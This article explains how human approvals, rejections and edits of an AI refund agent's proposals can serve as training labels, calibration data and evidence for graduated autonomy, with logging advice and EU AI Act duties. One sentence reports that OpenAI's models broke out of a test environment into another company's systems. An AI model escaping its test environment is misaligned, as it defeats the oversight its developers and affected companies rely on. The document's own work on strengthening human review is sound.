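# Using human review decisions on AI outputs as training and calibration labels

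## What are review decisions used for besides stopping mistakes?

In many organisations that use AI systems, an employee reviews the system's output before it takes effect. The system drafts a reply, a medical note or a payment, and the employee approves, rejects or edits it. The primary purpose of these review decisions is to stop mistakes, but they also record a person's judgement of each output. Organisations can use those records to train the system, to check how reliable its confidence scores are, and to decide when it can work with less supervision.

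*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers build AI agents, which are language models that take actions through software as well as write text. It reports that most production systems include points where an operator can approve or reject a proposed action or supply a correction. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from a Singapore government agency, distinguishes four levels of human involvement, ranging from a person approving every action to a person only observing and perhaps auditing the work afterwards.

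Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, the order record and the shop's refund rules, then proposes a full refund, a partial refund or a refusal. A member of staff approves, rejects or edits each proposal before the shop pays anything. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists authorising large refunds among the actions that call for human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The accumulated review decisions are the obvious evidence to base that confidence on.

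### One refund, four uses

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base and attaches a photograph. The shop gives full refunds for goods that arrive damaged unless it and the customer have agreed otherwise, so the agent proposes a full refund. But the reviewer remembers that the customer agreed by phone the day before to keep the lamp and accept a partial refund. Nobody entered the call in the order record. The reviewer changes the proposal to a partial refund and releases it.

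The edit stopped the mistake, and the shop pays what it agreed to pay. For that purpose, it doesn't matter why the reviewer stepped in or whether the agent could have gotten the case right.

To train on the edit, the shop has to treat it as a label, meaning a recorded judgement that a learning or measuring procedure takes as the right answer for a case. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) covers three ways to do this: train the model to reproduce the edited version, train it to prefer the edited version to its own draft, or treat the size of the edit as a penalty. All three would teach the wrong lesson in the lamp case. The agent's inputs included the cracked base and the photograph but not the phone call, so it would learn that customers with cracked lamps get part of their money back.

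This is a frequent problem in at least one real deployment. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied a product that listens to medical appointments and drafts clinical notes, which clinicians then correct. Across 30,000 encounters in more than 50 specialties, the paper estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change with no support in the model's inputs. The clinicians weren't necessarily wrong, since they may often have known something the model had no access to. But a model trained on such edits learns to add plausible details it has no evidence for. In experiments with simulated edits of hospital summaries, training on unfiltered edits increased unsupported content. Filtering out the unsupported and purely personal edits avoided most of that increase and kept much of the benefit.

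The third use is calibration. Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and calibration adjusts that score so that outputs scored 90% are right about 90% of the time. An output is right if it meets the rubric, the written criteria by which reviewers judge it. The shop's rubric is its refund rules, in enough detail that two members of staff could apply them to the same lamp. By that rubric the full refund was wrong, because the customer had agreed to something else. So the lamp belongs in the calibration data as a miss, even though it makes a bad training example. Unrecorded phone calls are one reason proposals fail, and leaving those failures out would make the scores too high.

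The same kind of label can also be used to test an automated judge, a second model that scores the first one's outputs in place of a human reviewer. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation tool from Singapore's government technology agency that sets up three candidate judges for each rubric and compares their verdicts with human labels. If none agrees with the human labels well enough, the tool withholds the automated score and flags the rubric for further human review or for changes to the rubric or the judges.

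Finally, the edit is evidence about whether the shop still needs a reviewer. Without one, the shop would have paid full price despite the agreement, so the edit counts against reducing review for this kind of case. A long run of deserved approvals would count in favour, and the record might eventually pass a promotion gate, the test that decides whether review of a task can be reduced. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system that uses each human correction twice, as training data and in the correction rate that governs promotion.

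Suppose a less careful reviewer handles the lamp case. This reviewer is busy, doesn't recall the phone call, and approves the full refund. The approval is a mistake as a work decision, because the shop overpays. But it is a better training label than the careful reviewer's edit, because a full refund is the right answer given the information the agent had. The calibration data records the agent's answer as correct when it was wrong. In the case for less review, the approval counts as a success, even though this is exactly the kind of failure the shop would want to know about. No single rule for cleaning up the record, such as trusting the careful reviewers or throwing out the edits, fixes all of these problems, because each use requires different information from the reviewer's decision.

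### Autonomy that a system has to earn

The fourth use is part of a wider idea called graduated autonomy, in which a system gets more freedom to act, task by task, as evidence of its reliability accumulates. At first, a person might check everything the refund agent does. Later, the agent might pay small claims for damaged goods without approval, while staff keep checking large claims and refusals.

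Using an agent's track record to decide how much human approval it needs is now mainstream advice. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came out of a meeting of AI safety researchers, companies and government bodies in May of that year. Its companion report on AI agents says that approval requirements can relax as agents demonstrate reliability, so that "expanded agent autonomy is earned rather than granted by default". It tells developers to base that relaxation on data about the agent's actual performance, and not to fix the level of autonomy in advance.

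The Consensus describes itself as a scientific agreement, not a policy document, and its contributors concede that regulation has yet to catch up with such autonomy. But government agencies give much the same advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, recommends that organisations deploy agents progressively, "with autonomy increasing only as confidence and assurance measures mature", though it gives no figure for how much confidence is enough. It published this advice in July, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

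What organisations do in practice may be simpler than the advice. In one case from the Singapore framework, a company called Dayos handed its internal IT requests to an agent and sorted them into tiers. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, go through with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to sign off before the agent acts, and the agent doesn't touch the last 10%. The agent's autonomy varies by task, but Dayos assigned the tiers before launch, based on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. These criteria describe the task, whereas a record of review decisions is supposed to show how often this particular agent gets the task right.

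### Defects, catches and false rejections

To get an answer out of the record, the shop needs to keep three quantities apart.

The defect rate is the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong by the rubric, whether or not anyone notices. The full refund for the lamp is a defect whether the careful reviewer or the busy one checks it. A refusal sent to a customer whose goods arrived broken is also a defect.

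The catch rate is the share of defective outputs that reviewers reject or correct. It rises when a careful reviewer corrects a defective output and falls when a busy reviewer approves one.

The false-rejection rate is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer rejects. For example, a reviewer who finds a customer's tone suspicious and blocks a refund that the rules plainly allow raises this rate.

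None of the three is directly visible in the shop's log. What the log shows is how often staff step in. Call the defect rate *d*, the catch rate *c* and the false-rejection rate *f*, and leave aside edits that only polish the wording. Then the share of proposals that staff stop or correct is

*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

The first term is the defects reviewers catch, and the second is the sound proposals they turn away. A low total can mean that the agent makes few defective proposals (*d* is small), but it can equally mean that reviewers miss most of the defects (*c* is small), so it isn't evidence by itself that the agent is reliable. If staff approve everything unread, *c* and *f* are both zero, and the log shows no rejections however many defects the agent produces. IMDA therefore tells organisations to treat a low rate of human overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and Weber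 and Taneja identify the same weakness in their own promotion rule.

The formula also shows why a review process can be good at stopping mistakes and still be a poor source of evidence, or the reverse. With review in place, the errors that get through are *d* × (1 − *c*) of all proposals, so a team with good reviewers can tolerate a mediocre agent. Without review, the share is *d*. Deciding whether review can stop therefore requires an estimate of *d*, which can't be calculated from the log without knowing roughly how good the reviewers are. Finding that out takes an outside check, such as planting known mistakes in the queue or having a second person judge a sample of cases.

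### How a work decision differs from an annotation

Most standard methods for training and testing models were developed for purpose-made annotations rather than review decisions. An annotator gets a case and a set of instructions, and only has to produce a label.

Jeong and colleagues needed human labels to check their simulated edits. They drew on a pool of 11 nurse practitioners with hospital experience and gave them a written guide. Three nurse practitioners judged each of 25 edits, using the drafts from before and after the edit and a summary written by a clinician. The majority verdict became the label. The 75 judgements took 22.5 hours, an average of 18 minutes each.

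Reviewers working through a queue of refunds don't have 18 minutes to spend on each one. AWS's guidance for its cloud customers, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends a workflow that gives reviewers a set time to decide and typically blocks the action if no one responds. AWS also warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". It offers no measurements for this, but the concern is reasonable, and it applies most to reviewing every action, which would otherwise yield the most labels.

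The reviewer has also seen the agent's answer before forming a view, which may bias the verdict towards it. This only partly distinguishes review from annotation, because annotators often work from suggestions too. In the tool that Tan and colleagues describe, people see an automated judge's proposed verdict while they label outputs. To keep them from accepting it without thinking, the tool makes them choose a label from the rubric's options and gives them no plain approve-or-reject button.

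Probably the deepest difference is that an annotator judges only whether an output is correct by the rubric, while a reviewer judges that and decides what to do now with the same click. The shop's staff might approve a refund that the rules don't cover because the sum is small and the customer is furious. They might reject a valid one because they want to see the returned parcel first. These decisions can be sensible, but they are wrong as labels of whether the output was correct.

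On the other hand, people doing the real work arguably have context and a stake in the outcome that a hired annotator lacks. The best evidence here is *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which 40 Airbnb customer support staff annotated AI-suggested replies while serving customers, over more than 5,000 cases. The staff recorded which of two suggestions they preferred, whether they adopted it and why, whether the source documents were relevant, and what was missing. The researchers compared these labels with those from Airbnb's older process, in which people annotated logged and simulated conversations offline. Agreement was higher for the live labels on all three questions that could be compared, which were preference (0.832 against 0.635), adoption (0.775 against 0.721), and relevance (0.923 against 0.436).

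Agreement in those numbers means that human experts and a language model judged the annotation to be consistent with the reply the staff member sent. It doesn't mean that two people independently reached the same verdict. Someone who has just written a reply can easily annotate in line with it, even if the reply was poor. Models trained on the live labels also scored better than models trained on the offline ones (0.713 against 0.691 for helpfulness, from a starting point of 0.658), but the test cases came from the live process too, which may have favoured the live-trained models. Customers on this channel expected an answer within hours, and live chat would leave much less time to annotate.

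The Airbnb result does support asking staff more than one question. The labels came from a form with separate fields, and a follow-up on about 2,000 cases found that staff could fill in most of it after serving the customer. Waiting until the conversation had ended made a negligible difference to agreement on preference, adoption and relevance. Only the question about missing knowledge had noticeably lower agreement, at 63.9% afterwards compared with 76.5% during the conversation.

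*RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing robot training data, makes the same separation more strictly. It gives each attempt at a task a review verdict (accepted, needs review, retry recommended or rejected) and records in a separate field whether the attempt may enter the training set. An attempt that awaits further human inspection can still be fit for training, and a failure that a person has approved can be kept out of the examples the robot learns to imitate. If the shop's log had a second field like that, the reviewer could release the partial refund for the lamp and still exclude it from the agent's next round of training.

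## What must be recorded for a review decision to serve as a label later?

Keeping the lamp out of the agent's next round of training requires knowing that the reviewer's edit was based on a phone call. The reviewer knows this when making the edit, but probably nobody will six months later, when an engineer puts together the training data. Much of the information a label needs takes the reviewer or the software only seconds to log at the time, and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

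### The agent's input and output

The record starts with the exact input, which for the refund agent means the customer's message, the photograph, the order record, the refund rules and the agent's instructions. The shop needs to save a copy of the order record rather than a link, because staff keep changing it. If someone adds the lamp customer's phone call the next morning, anyone who follows the link later will conclude that the agent had the information and ignored it. Without a copy of the input as it stood, the shop can't train on the case, since a training example pairs an input with an answer. It also can't run a newer version of the agent on the same case to see whether it does better.

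*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for agents that write software, and parts of it also apply to refunds. The format can hold a digest of each policy or other document the agent used. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature on the whole record proves that nobody has changed it since signing, but Kainan and Hershman point out that it doesn't prove the record is complete or true.

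The record must also include the output word for word, the original confidence score, which is needed for calibration, and the version of the agent. Kainan and Hershman's format has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that actually answered, which can be a particular dated release. Both fields are optional, but a team that wants labels should always fill them in, along with the versions of the agent's instructions and tools.

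AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* warns against collecting ratings without linking them to specific agent behaviour or prompt versions, because nobody can then tell which change made the agent better or worse. Without version numbers, the shop might also reduce review of the current agent based on approvals of an older version's outputs.

### The reviewer's decision

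An approval is hard to interpret unless the shop knows what the reviewer had on screen. Apache Airflow, open-source software for running sequences of automated tasks, has a feature that pauses an agent until a person approves its output, rejects it or asks for changes. According to Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, reviewers using recent versions can respond from either of two pages. Only one displays the output, so a reviewer could approve it from the other without having read it. If the record doesn't include what was on screen, the shop can't tell whether the reviewer overlooked a mistake or was never shown it. The record should also note whether the reviewer could see the agent's answer before reaching a verdict.

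The record of the verdict needs to include the full text before and after any edit, because a flag of "edited" alone could mean a corrected amount or a friendlier greeting. It helps to store the refund decision, the amount and the message to the customer separately, so that a rewritten greeting isn't counted as a correction to the refund.

In the Airflow feature, the reviewer describes the change they want and the agent writes a new version, up to a default limit of five versions. Approval of the fourth version is no evidence that the first was good, so each verdict has to be linked to a specific version. Airflow numbers the rounds, and recent releases also store a digest of the output the reviewer asked to change if the recovery option is on. If a restarted task produces a different output, Airflow prompts the reviewer again instead of reusing the old feedback. The same rule makes sense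 for labels, so that a verdict on one output isn't reused for a different one.

The record also needs a reason code, an entry from a short fixed list that explains the verdict. The shop's list might be:

- correct by the refund rules
- wrong by the refund rules, on information the agent had
- wrong because of a fact the agent didn't have
- correct, but not to be paid yet
- exception to the rules, made for goodwill
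- wording only
- cannot tell

A free-text comment is also worth keeping, since no short list covers every reason. A language model can sort comments into categories later, but it can't recover a reason the reviewer never wrote down. In the lamp case, an engineer would know from the third code to keep the edit out of training and leave it in the calibration data.

Severity is the harm a defect would have done if it had gone through. A refund that is a few cents too high and a full payout on a fraudulent claim are both defects, and without a severity field, a promotion gate counts them equally. Reviewers need to judge severity during the review, because a defect they catch causes no visible harm to assess later.

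The rubric version matters because rules change. If the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, some of last month's correct approvals become wrong under the new rules. An engineer who doesn't know which rules applied to each decision will mistake the policy change for disagreement between reviewers.

The shop also needs to record who reviewed each case. Otherwise it can't estimate how good individual reviewers are, or set aside the labels of a reviewer who turns out to approve everything. A code works as well as a name, as long as each reviewer keeps the same one from case to case.

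To measure how long a review took, the shop should log when the reviewer opened the case and when they answered. AWS recommends storing when the reviewer got the request and when they answered, but the gap between those times includes waiting. A four-hour gap could include only three seconds of reading. Even with an accurate review time, a fast approval is only weak evidence of carelessness, since many refunds are simple.

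The last field is the later outcome, if the shop ever learns it: a complaint, a payment dispute, or a returned parcel that turns out not to contain the product. This can show that a reviewer was wrong without anyone reviewing the case again. But customers often complain when they get too little money and rarely when they get too much, so if the shop has heard nothing, it should record "nothing known by this date", never "correct". Customer satisfaction, one of the business outcomes that AWS recommends tracking, has the same problem, because an overpaid customer is likely to be satisfied.

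### Three judgements behind one button

A customer is returning an unused kettle within the return window. The shop's rules allow a full refund and let staff decide when to pay it. The agent proposes a full refund. The courier's tracking shows that the parcel is still on its way, and the reviewer wants to see the kettle first, so they click "reject". Three days later the kettle arrives in perfect condition, and a colleague pays the full refund by hand through the shop's payment system.

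The review log now contains a return that met the rules, a proposed full refund and a rejection. Training that treats rejected outputs as wrong will push the agent away from full refunds for unused goods returned on time. With enough such cases, the agent may start refusing refunds to customers who are entitled to them. The reviewer acted reasonably, and the customer got the right refund. The mistake came from the button, which gave the reviewer only one way to express three different judgements.

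A reviewer may reject an output because it is wrong, because it is right but the shop shouldn't act on it yet, as with the kettle, or because the reviewer can't tell whether it is right. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a vase is cracked, a cautious reviewer will probably reject the refund, although nobody has established that the agent made a mistake.

"Cannot tell" decisions are awkward to handle even when they have their own code. Counting them as defects makes the agent look worse than it is, and dropping them probably makes it look better, because the remaining cases are easier. Some need adjudication because a more senior reviewer might know the answer. In others, nobody could tell from the evidence, so the agent arguably should have asked for a better photograph instead of proposing a refund. A comment such as "photo too blurred" helps to separate these two kinds of case.

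Combining rejections made for different reasons can also distort decisions about autonomy, even if nobody trains on them. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scheme that scores agents from 0 to 100 and gives them more freedom as the score rises. Safety makes up 20% of the score and is capped by the rate at which operators reject proposed actions, so if they reject 30%, safety can't exceed 70. Assuming the capped figure goes into the total, an agent with perfect marks on everything else would reach at most 94. The top tier starts at 91, but an agent needs five points more than a tier's lower limit to be promoted into it, so it would need 96. The scheme as AWS describes it doesn't distinguish between reasons for rejection, so a refund agent that never made a mistake could miss the top tier because staff reject refunds when they prefer to wait for the parcel.

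The remedy is to ask the reviewer two questions: whether the proposal was right under the refund rules (yes, no or cannot tell), and what should happen now (pay as proposed, pay a different amount, hold or refuse). For a goodwill refund to a furious customer, the answers are "no" and "pay as proposed", so the agent doesn't learn that anger is grounds for a refund. The second question adds a click for the reviewer. The software can fill in the usual answers for a plain approval, but then some reviewers will accept them without thinking.

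### Cases that nobody judged

While staff review every proposal, the log covers everything the agent does. Once the shop reviews only some proposals, the log must also include how likely each one was to be selected for review.

Suppose the shop reviews all large claims and a random tenth of the small ones. In one month there are 100 large claims, of which 10 are defective, and 1,000 small claims. Staff review 100 of the small claims and find 2 defective. If reviewers catch every defect in the claims they review, the log contains 12 defects in 200 reviewed cases, or 6%. But the 2 defects in the sample suggest about 20 among all the small claims, so the best estimate of the agent's defect rate is 30 in 1,100, or 2.7%. To make this correction, an analyst has to know that each reviewed small claim represents ten small claims.

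When the software selects cases for review, it should store each case's probability of selection, whether or not it picks the case. The shop may change the sampling rate from month to month, or the software may send cases to review more often when the agent's confidence is low. An analyst who has only the reviewed cases can't work out these probabilities afterwards. If a reviewer pulls out a case because it looks odd, its selection probability is unknown, and the log should mark it as hand-picked. Such a case may still be good training material, but it can't count towards the defect rate in the same way as a sampled case. If a kind of claim has no chance of selection, no correction can supply the missing evidence.

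Unreviewed cases also need their own status, because software can easily record a missing response as a decision. If nobody answers in time and the system blocks the refund, the usual fallback in the AWS guidance, a carelessly designed log will show a rejection. The Apache Airflow tutorial *HITLOperator (Human-in-the-loop)* includes an approval step that defaults to "Reject" after one minute. In Airflow's code, a related step that collects form input defaults to "OK" unless the developer chooses another option. The results of these steps include the chosen option, the form input, the response time and the responder, but no separate marker for a timeout. Airflow's newer review feature for agents handles this better, with separate statuses for timeouts and for reviews that run out of rounds.

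Standing approvals create a similar problem on a larger scale. AWS describes "persistent trust grants", in which a reviewer approves a pattern of actions once and later actions that fit it go ahead without a new approval. If the shop did this for broken glassware and the log marked every such refund "approved", one judgement could produce hundreds of labels. The log could use these status codes instead: reviewed by a person, not selected, timed out and blocked, timed out and paid by default, and covered by a standing approval. Only in cases with the first status did a person judge that particular output.

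### What current tools and guidance include

AWS's page on critical decisions covers the approval log, its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends recording a rationale with every decision, and its page on feedback loops adds versions, severity and outcomes. The table combines the advice from these pages and compares it with Airflow's agent review feature.

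| Field | AWS guidance | Apache Airflow agent review |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Data sources and agent's reasoning | Prompt |
| Output and agent version | Proposed action; version in feedback guidance | Every output, no version |
| What the reviewer had on screen | Stored decision context | No |
| Verdict and edited text | Decision | Action and each new version |
| Reason | Free-text rationale; type of fault in feedback guidance | Free-text feedback |
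| Severity | In feedback guidance | No |
| Rubric version | No | No |
| Reviewer identity | Yes | Not in the feature's own data |
| Time taken | Request and response times | Not in the feature's own data |
| Later outcome | Business metrics in feedback guidance | No |
| Selection probability | No | No |
| Timeouts | Escalation events | Separate status |

A team that followed all of AWS's advice would have most of the record, but the team would have to join the approval log to the feedback data. The fault types that AWS suggests (quality issue, capability gap, tool failure and behavioural misalignment) help an engineer find what went wrong. None of them fits the kettle, because they apply only when something did go wrong. Airflow users can fill some gaps with its general approval steps, which log the responder and the response time and let developers add form fields, such as one for a reason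 code.

Neither has a place for the rubric version or the selection probability, which is understandable because these logs mainly exist to establish who authorised an action. *Traccia* (2026) presents a platform for documenting compliance that has the same emphasis. Its review step records the approval decision, the reviewer's identity and any comments. An auditor may need little more than that, but a person's authorisation is weak evidence that the output was correct.

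### Legal duties

The EU AI Act requires logging and oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists healthcare, employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as areas where agents may qualify, but notes that working in one of these areas doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants may well fall under these rules, while a shop's refund agent most likely doesn't.

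The duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an overview from the law firm Cooley. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Older compliance guides, such as *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still give August 2026 as the deadline.

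artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Remote biometric identification is the only category for which it requires logs to identify the people who verified a result. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to do it. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither article mentions reasons for a verdict, rubric versions or selection probabilities.

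Legal scholars and engineers disagree about how much more the Act implies. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together, and proposes also recording oversight checkpoints, repairs and who owned the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) emphasizes Article 14, which requires that people can understand, intervene in and override a high-risk system. On that view, a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. The second reading seems closer to the text, since Article 12 spells out human steps only for biometric identification. Under either reading, a company could fully meet the logging duty and still have very few usable labels.

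Privacy law matters more to the shop. A log with named reviewers is also a record of how fast each employee works and how often they make mistakes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people, whether or not the AI Act treats the agent as high-risk, so the shop needs a lawful basis for keeping the log. It must tell staff what the log is for, limit it to what that purpose requires and delete personal data it no longer needs. Systematic monitoring of employees may also require a formal impact assessment. According to the European Commission page, employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

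These duties can conflict with keeping complete records. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual who oversaw the AI. Recording the individual would have required changes to the company's login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

The shop's best compromise is probably to give each reviewer a code and keep the list linking codes to names separately, with restricted access and a deletion date. The codes remain personal data as long as the shop can link them to people, but engineers can work with the labels without knowing whose they are. Keeping the log out of performance reviews would also be wise, because reviewers who expect their manager to count rejections may reject less, which would make the labels worse.

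### One refund in two records

Here is the kettle return in full, beside the sort of record that a basic approve-or-reject tool would leave.

| Field | Full record | Thin record |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Copies of the message, order record, courier tracking, refund rules and instructions, with digests | Link to the order |
| Output | Full refund, draft message to customer, confidence 91% | Full refund |
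| Agent version | Dated model release, instructions version 14, tools version 3 | — |
| Selection probability | 1 (staff review every proposal) | — |
| Review status | Reviewed by a person | — |
| On the reviewer's screen | Message, tracking and proposed refund; confidence hidden | — |
| Right by the rubric? | Yes | — |
| Action | Hold | Rejected |
| Edited text | None | — |
| Reason code | Correct, but not to be paid yet | — |
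| Comment | "Parcel still with courier" | — |
| Severity | No defect | — |
| Rubric version | Refund rules of 1 March | — |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 07 | Employee's name |
| Times | Queued 10:02, opened 10:40, decided 10:41 | 10:41 |
| Later outcome | Kettle arrived unused after three days; full refund paid | — |
| Use in training | Yes, with the full refund as the right answer | — |

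## How do approvals, rejections and edits become training signals?

A full record lets an engineer tell which review decisions are fit for training. The agent can learn the most from an edit, because it leaves two versions of the same text, the agent's and the reviewer's. It can learn much less from bare approvals and rejections, although companies have trained widely used products on them.

### One edited letter, three training methods

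Suppose a customer who paid extra for express delivery returns an unused toaster. The agent's inputs include a refund rule that excludes this surcharge. The agent drafts a letter: "We will refund your order in full within five days." The reviewer changes it to "We will refund everything except the express surcharge within five days."

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, by Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, analyses three ways to train on an edit like this. In the notation used here, *x* is the agent's inputs, *y* is its draft and *y*′ is the reviewer's version. The probability that a model π produces *y* given *x* is π(*y* | *x*), and π₀ is the model before training.

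The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which treats the reviewer's letter as a text to reproduce. Training adjusts π to maximise the average, over all recorded cases, of

log π(*y*′ | *x*)

This number rises as the model becomes more likely to write the reviewer's letter word for word. The formula doesn't include the draft *y*, so the training signal doesn't identify "in full" as the mistake.

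Preference learning uses both letters and assumes only that the reviewer's version is better than the draft. Misra and colleagues use a common form of it called direct preference optimisation, which maximises the average of

log σ( β log [π(*y*′ | *x*) / π₀(*y*′ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] )

The first fraction is how many times more likely the reviewer's letter has become through training, and the second is the same for the draft. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the positive constant β controls how far the model moves from π₀. Before training, both fractions are 1, so the difference in the brackets is 0 and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the reviewer's letter and halves that of the draft, the difference becomes β × log 4, and with β at 0.1 the value of σ rises to about 0.53. Because the objective depends only on this difference,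 it can improve even while the reviewer's letter becomes less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls by a larger factor.

The remaining method turns the edit into a cost. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that changes one text into the other. Counted in words, the reviewer replaced four and added one, so the distance is 5, or 0.5 for each word of the ten-word draft. Call this cost *c*. An engineer first fits a cost model *f* that predicts the cost of a draft, by minimising the average of

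(*f*(*x*, *y*) − *c*)²

Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes new letters and training favours the ones that score well. It minimises the average of

*f*(*x*, *y*) + β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

Here *y* is a new letter from the model being trained, and the second term penalises drifting away from π₀. This lets the model learn from letters that no reviewer has seen, but only if *f* predicts their cost well. As a precaution, the version that Misra and colleagues analyse uses the highest cost predicted by any of the cost models that fit the record about equally well.

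Edit distance measures how much of the text a reviewer changed, not how much harm the error would have done. Changing "will" to "cannot" in the toaster letter would turn a payment into a refusal, but give an edit distance of only 0.1. Adding a ten-word thank-you would give 1.0, even if the refund was right. The theory allows other measures, so the shop could weight a change in the refund amount far more heavily than a change in the greeting.

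### When each method works

Misra and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model trained by each method can fall short of an ideal model, which they define as the one whose drafts need the least editing, allowing for the drift penalty. For all three methods, halving the target error takes about four times as many cases.

For supervised fine-tuning, the result depends on how much reviewers improve the drafts. Let γ be the smallest chance that a reviewer turns a draft into the best possible letter in one edit, and let *D* be the distance between π₀ and the ideal model on a scale from 0 to 1. However much data the engineer collects, the guarantee allows an error proportional to (1 − γ) × *D*. If γ is 0.2, the edited letters can be up to 80% as far from the ideal as the drafts were, and a model that copies them perfectly will be just as far from it.

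Preference learning can use an edited letter that still has flaws. Suppose a reviewer corrects the surcharge in a letter but leaves a clumsy paragraph alone. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the clumsy paragraph, while preference learning teaches only that the corrected letter is better than the original. However, preference learning needs more pairs when the recorded ones reveal less about the letters that a newly trained model might write.

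The cost method is the most efficient choice when edits are partial and coverage of preferences is poor, as long as the original model already writes good letters reasonably often and the cost is simple enough to predict from limited data.

The guarantees for the first two methods also assume that reviewers tend to edit in the right direction. The chance that a reviewer changes letter A into letter B, relative to the chance of the reverse, has to match how strongly the ideal model favors B over A. This is hard to satisfy at a busy refund desk, where one reviewer may remove an apology that another would add.

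Since no method wins everywhere, the researchers also tried two combinations. The first, early ensembling, trains one model on the preference objective plus λ times the supervised objective, where λ sets the balance. The second, late ensembling, trains several models separately and chooses among them during use. At round *t* it picks the model with the lowest value of

*C* / *N* − α √(log *t* / *N*)

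*C* is the total amount of editing that model's drafts have needed so far, *N* is the number of times it has been used, and α is a constant. The first term favours models whose drafts have needed little editing, and the second gives rarely used models another chance.

The experiments covered summaries and emails, and a language model simulated the user. Each type of source article had a hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A thorough editor applied the whole list, while a partial editor applied a random part of it. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of editor and trained a small Llama model on them. They then measured how much a thorough editor changed the model's next 200 drafts. They didn't test the cost method because it was hard to implement. The table gives the average edit distance per word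 of the draft, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

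As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning on summaries helped a lot with a thorough editor and hardly at all with a partial one. Preference learning did best on emails, but with the thorough editor it produced worse summaries than no training. The ensembles were far better on summaries and unremarkable on emails. Their main advantage is that they never failed badly, as each one's largest shortfall from the best method was about 0.16, compared with 0.58 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.87 for preference learning. The results were similar when a different language model played the user at test time.

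These simulated users were easier to learn from than reviewers at a refund desk would be, because they had stable preferences and no private knowledge of the case beyond those preferences. Late ensembling also has a drawback in a real deployment, because reviewers have to handle some drafts from the weaker models while the system identifies the best one.

### What a bare approval or rejection can teach

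An approval without changes is an edit of length zero, and the three methods treat it differently. Supervised fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to write what it already wrote. In preference learning, *y* and *y*′ are the same text, so the two terms cancel and the case provides no training signal. In the cost method, the draft gets a cost of zero, the best possible score, which is informative only in comparison with drafts that needed edits.

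A draft that a reviewer approves carelessly also gets that perfect score, because under the theory a good draft is one that people leave alone. If reviewers approve everything, every draft scores perfectly and the agent has nothing to improve.

A bare rejection doesn't fit any of the three methods because it provides no better text to copy or compare with the draft, and no distance to measure. It rules out one of the agent's three options for the refund decision, but gives almost no information about how to write the letter. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of feedback evaluative rather than instructive, because a score doesn't show the model how to fix its mistake.

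Approvals are also weaker evidence than edits about whether an output was sound, because reviewers approve many defective outputs as well as most sound ones. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and reviewers catch half the defective outputs and reject 2% of the sound ones. An approved output is then sound about 95% of the time, only slightly better than the 90% for unreviewed outputs. But an output that reviewers reject or correct is defective about 74% of the time, up from 10%. An edit to the substance also supplies the correction, and it takes some effort, whereas a reviewer can approve an output without reading it.

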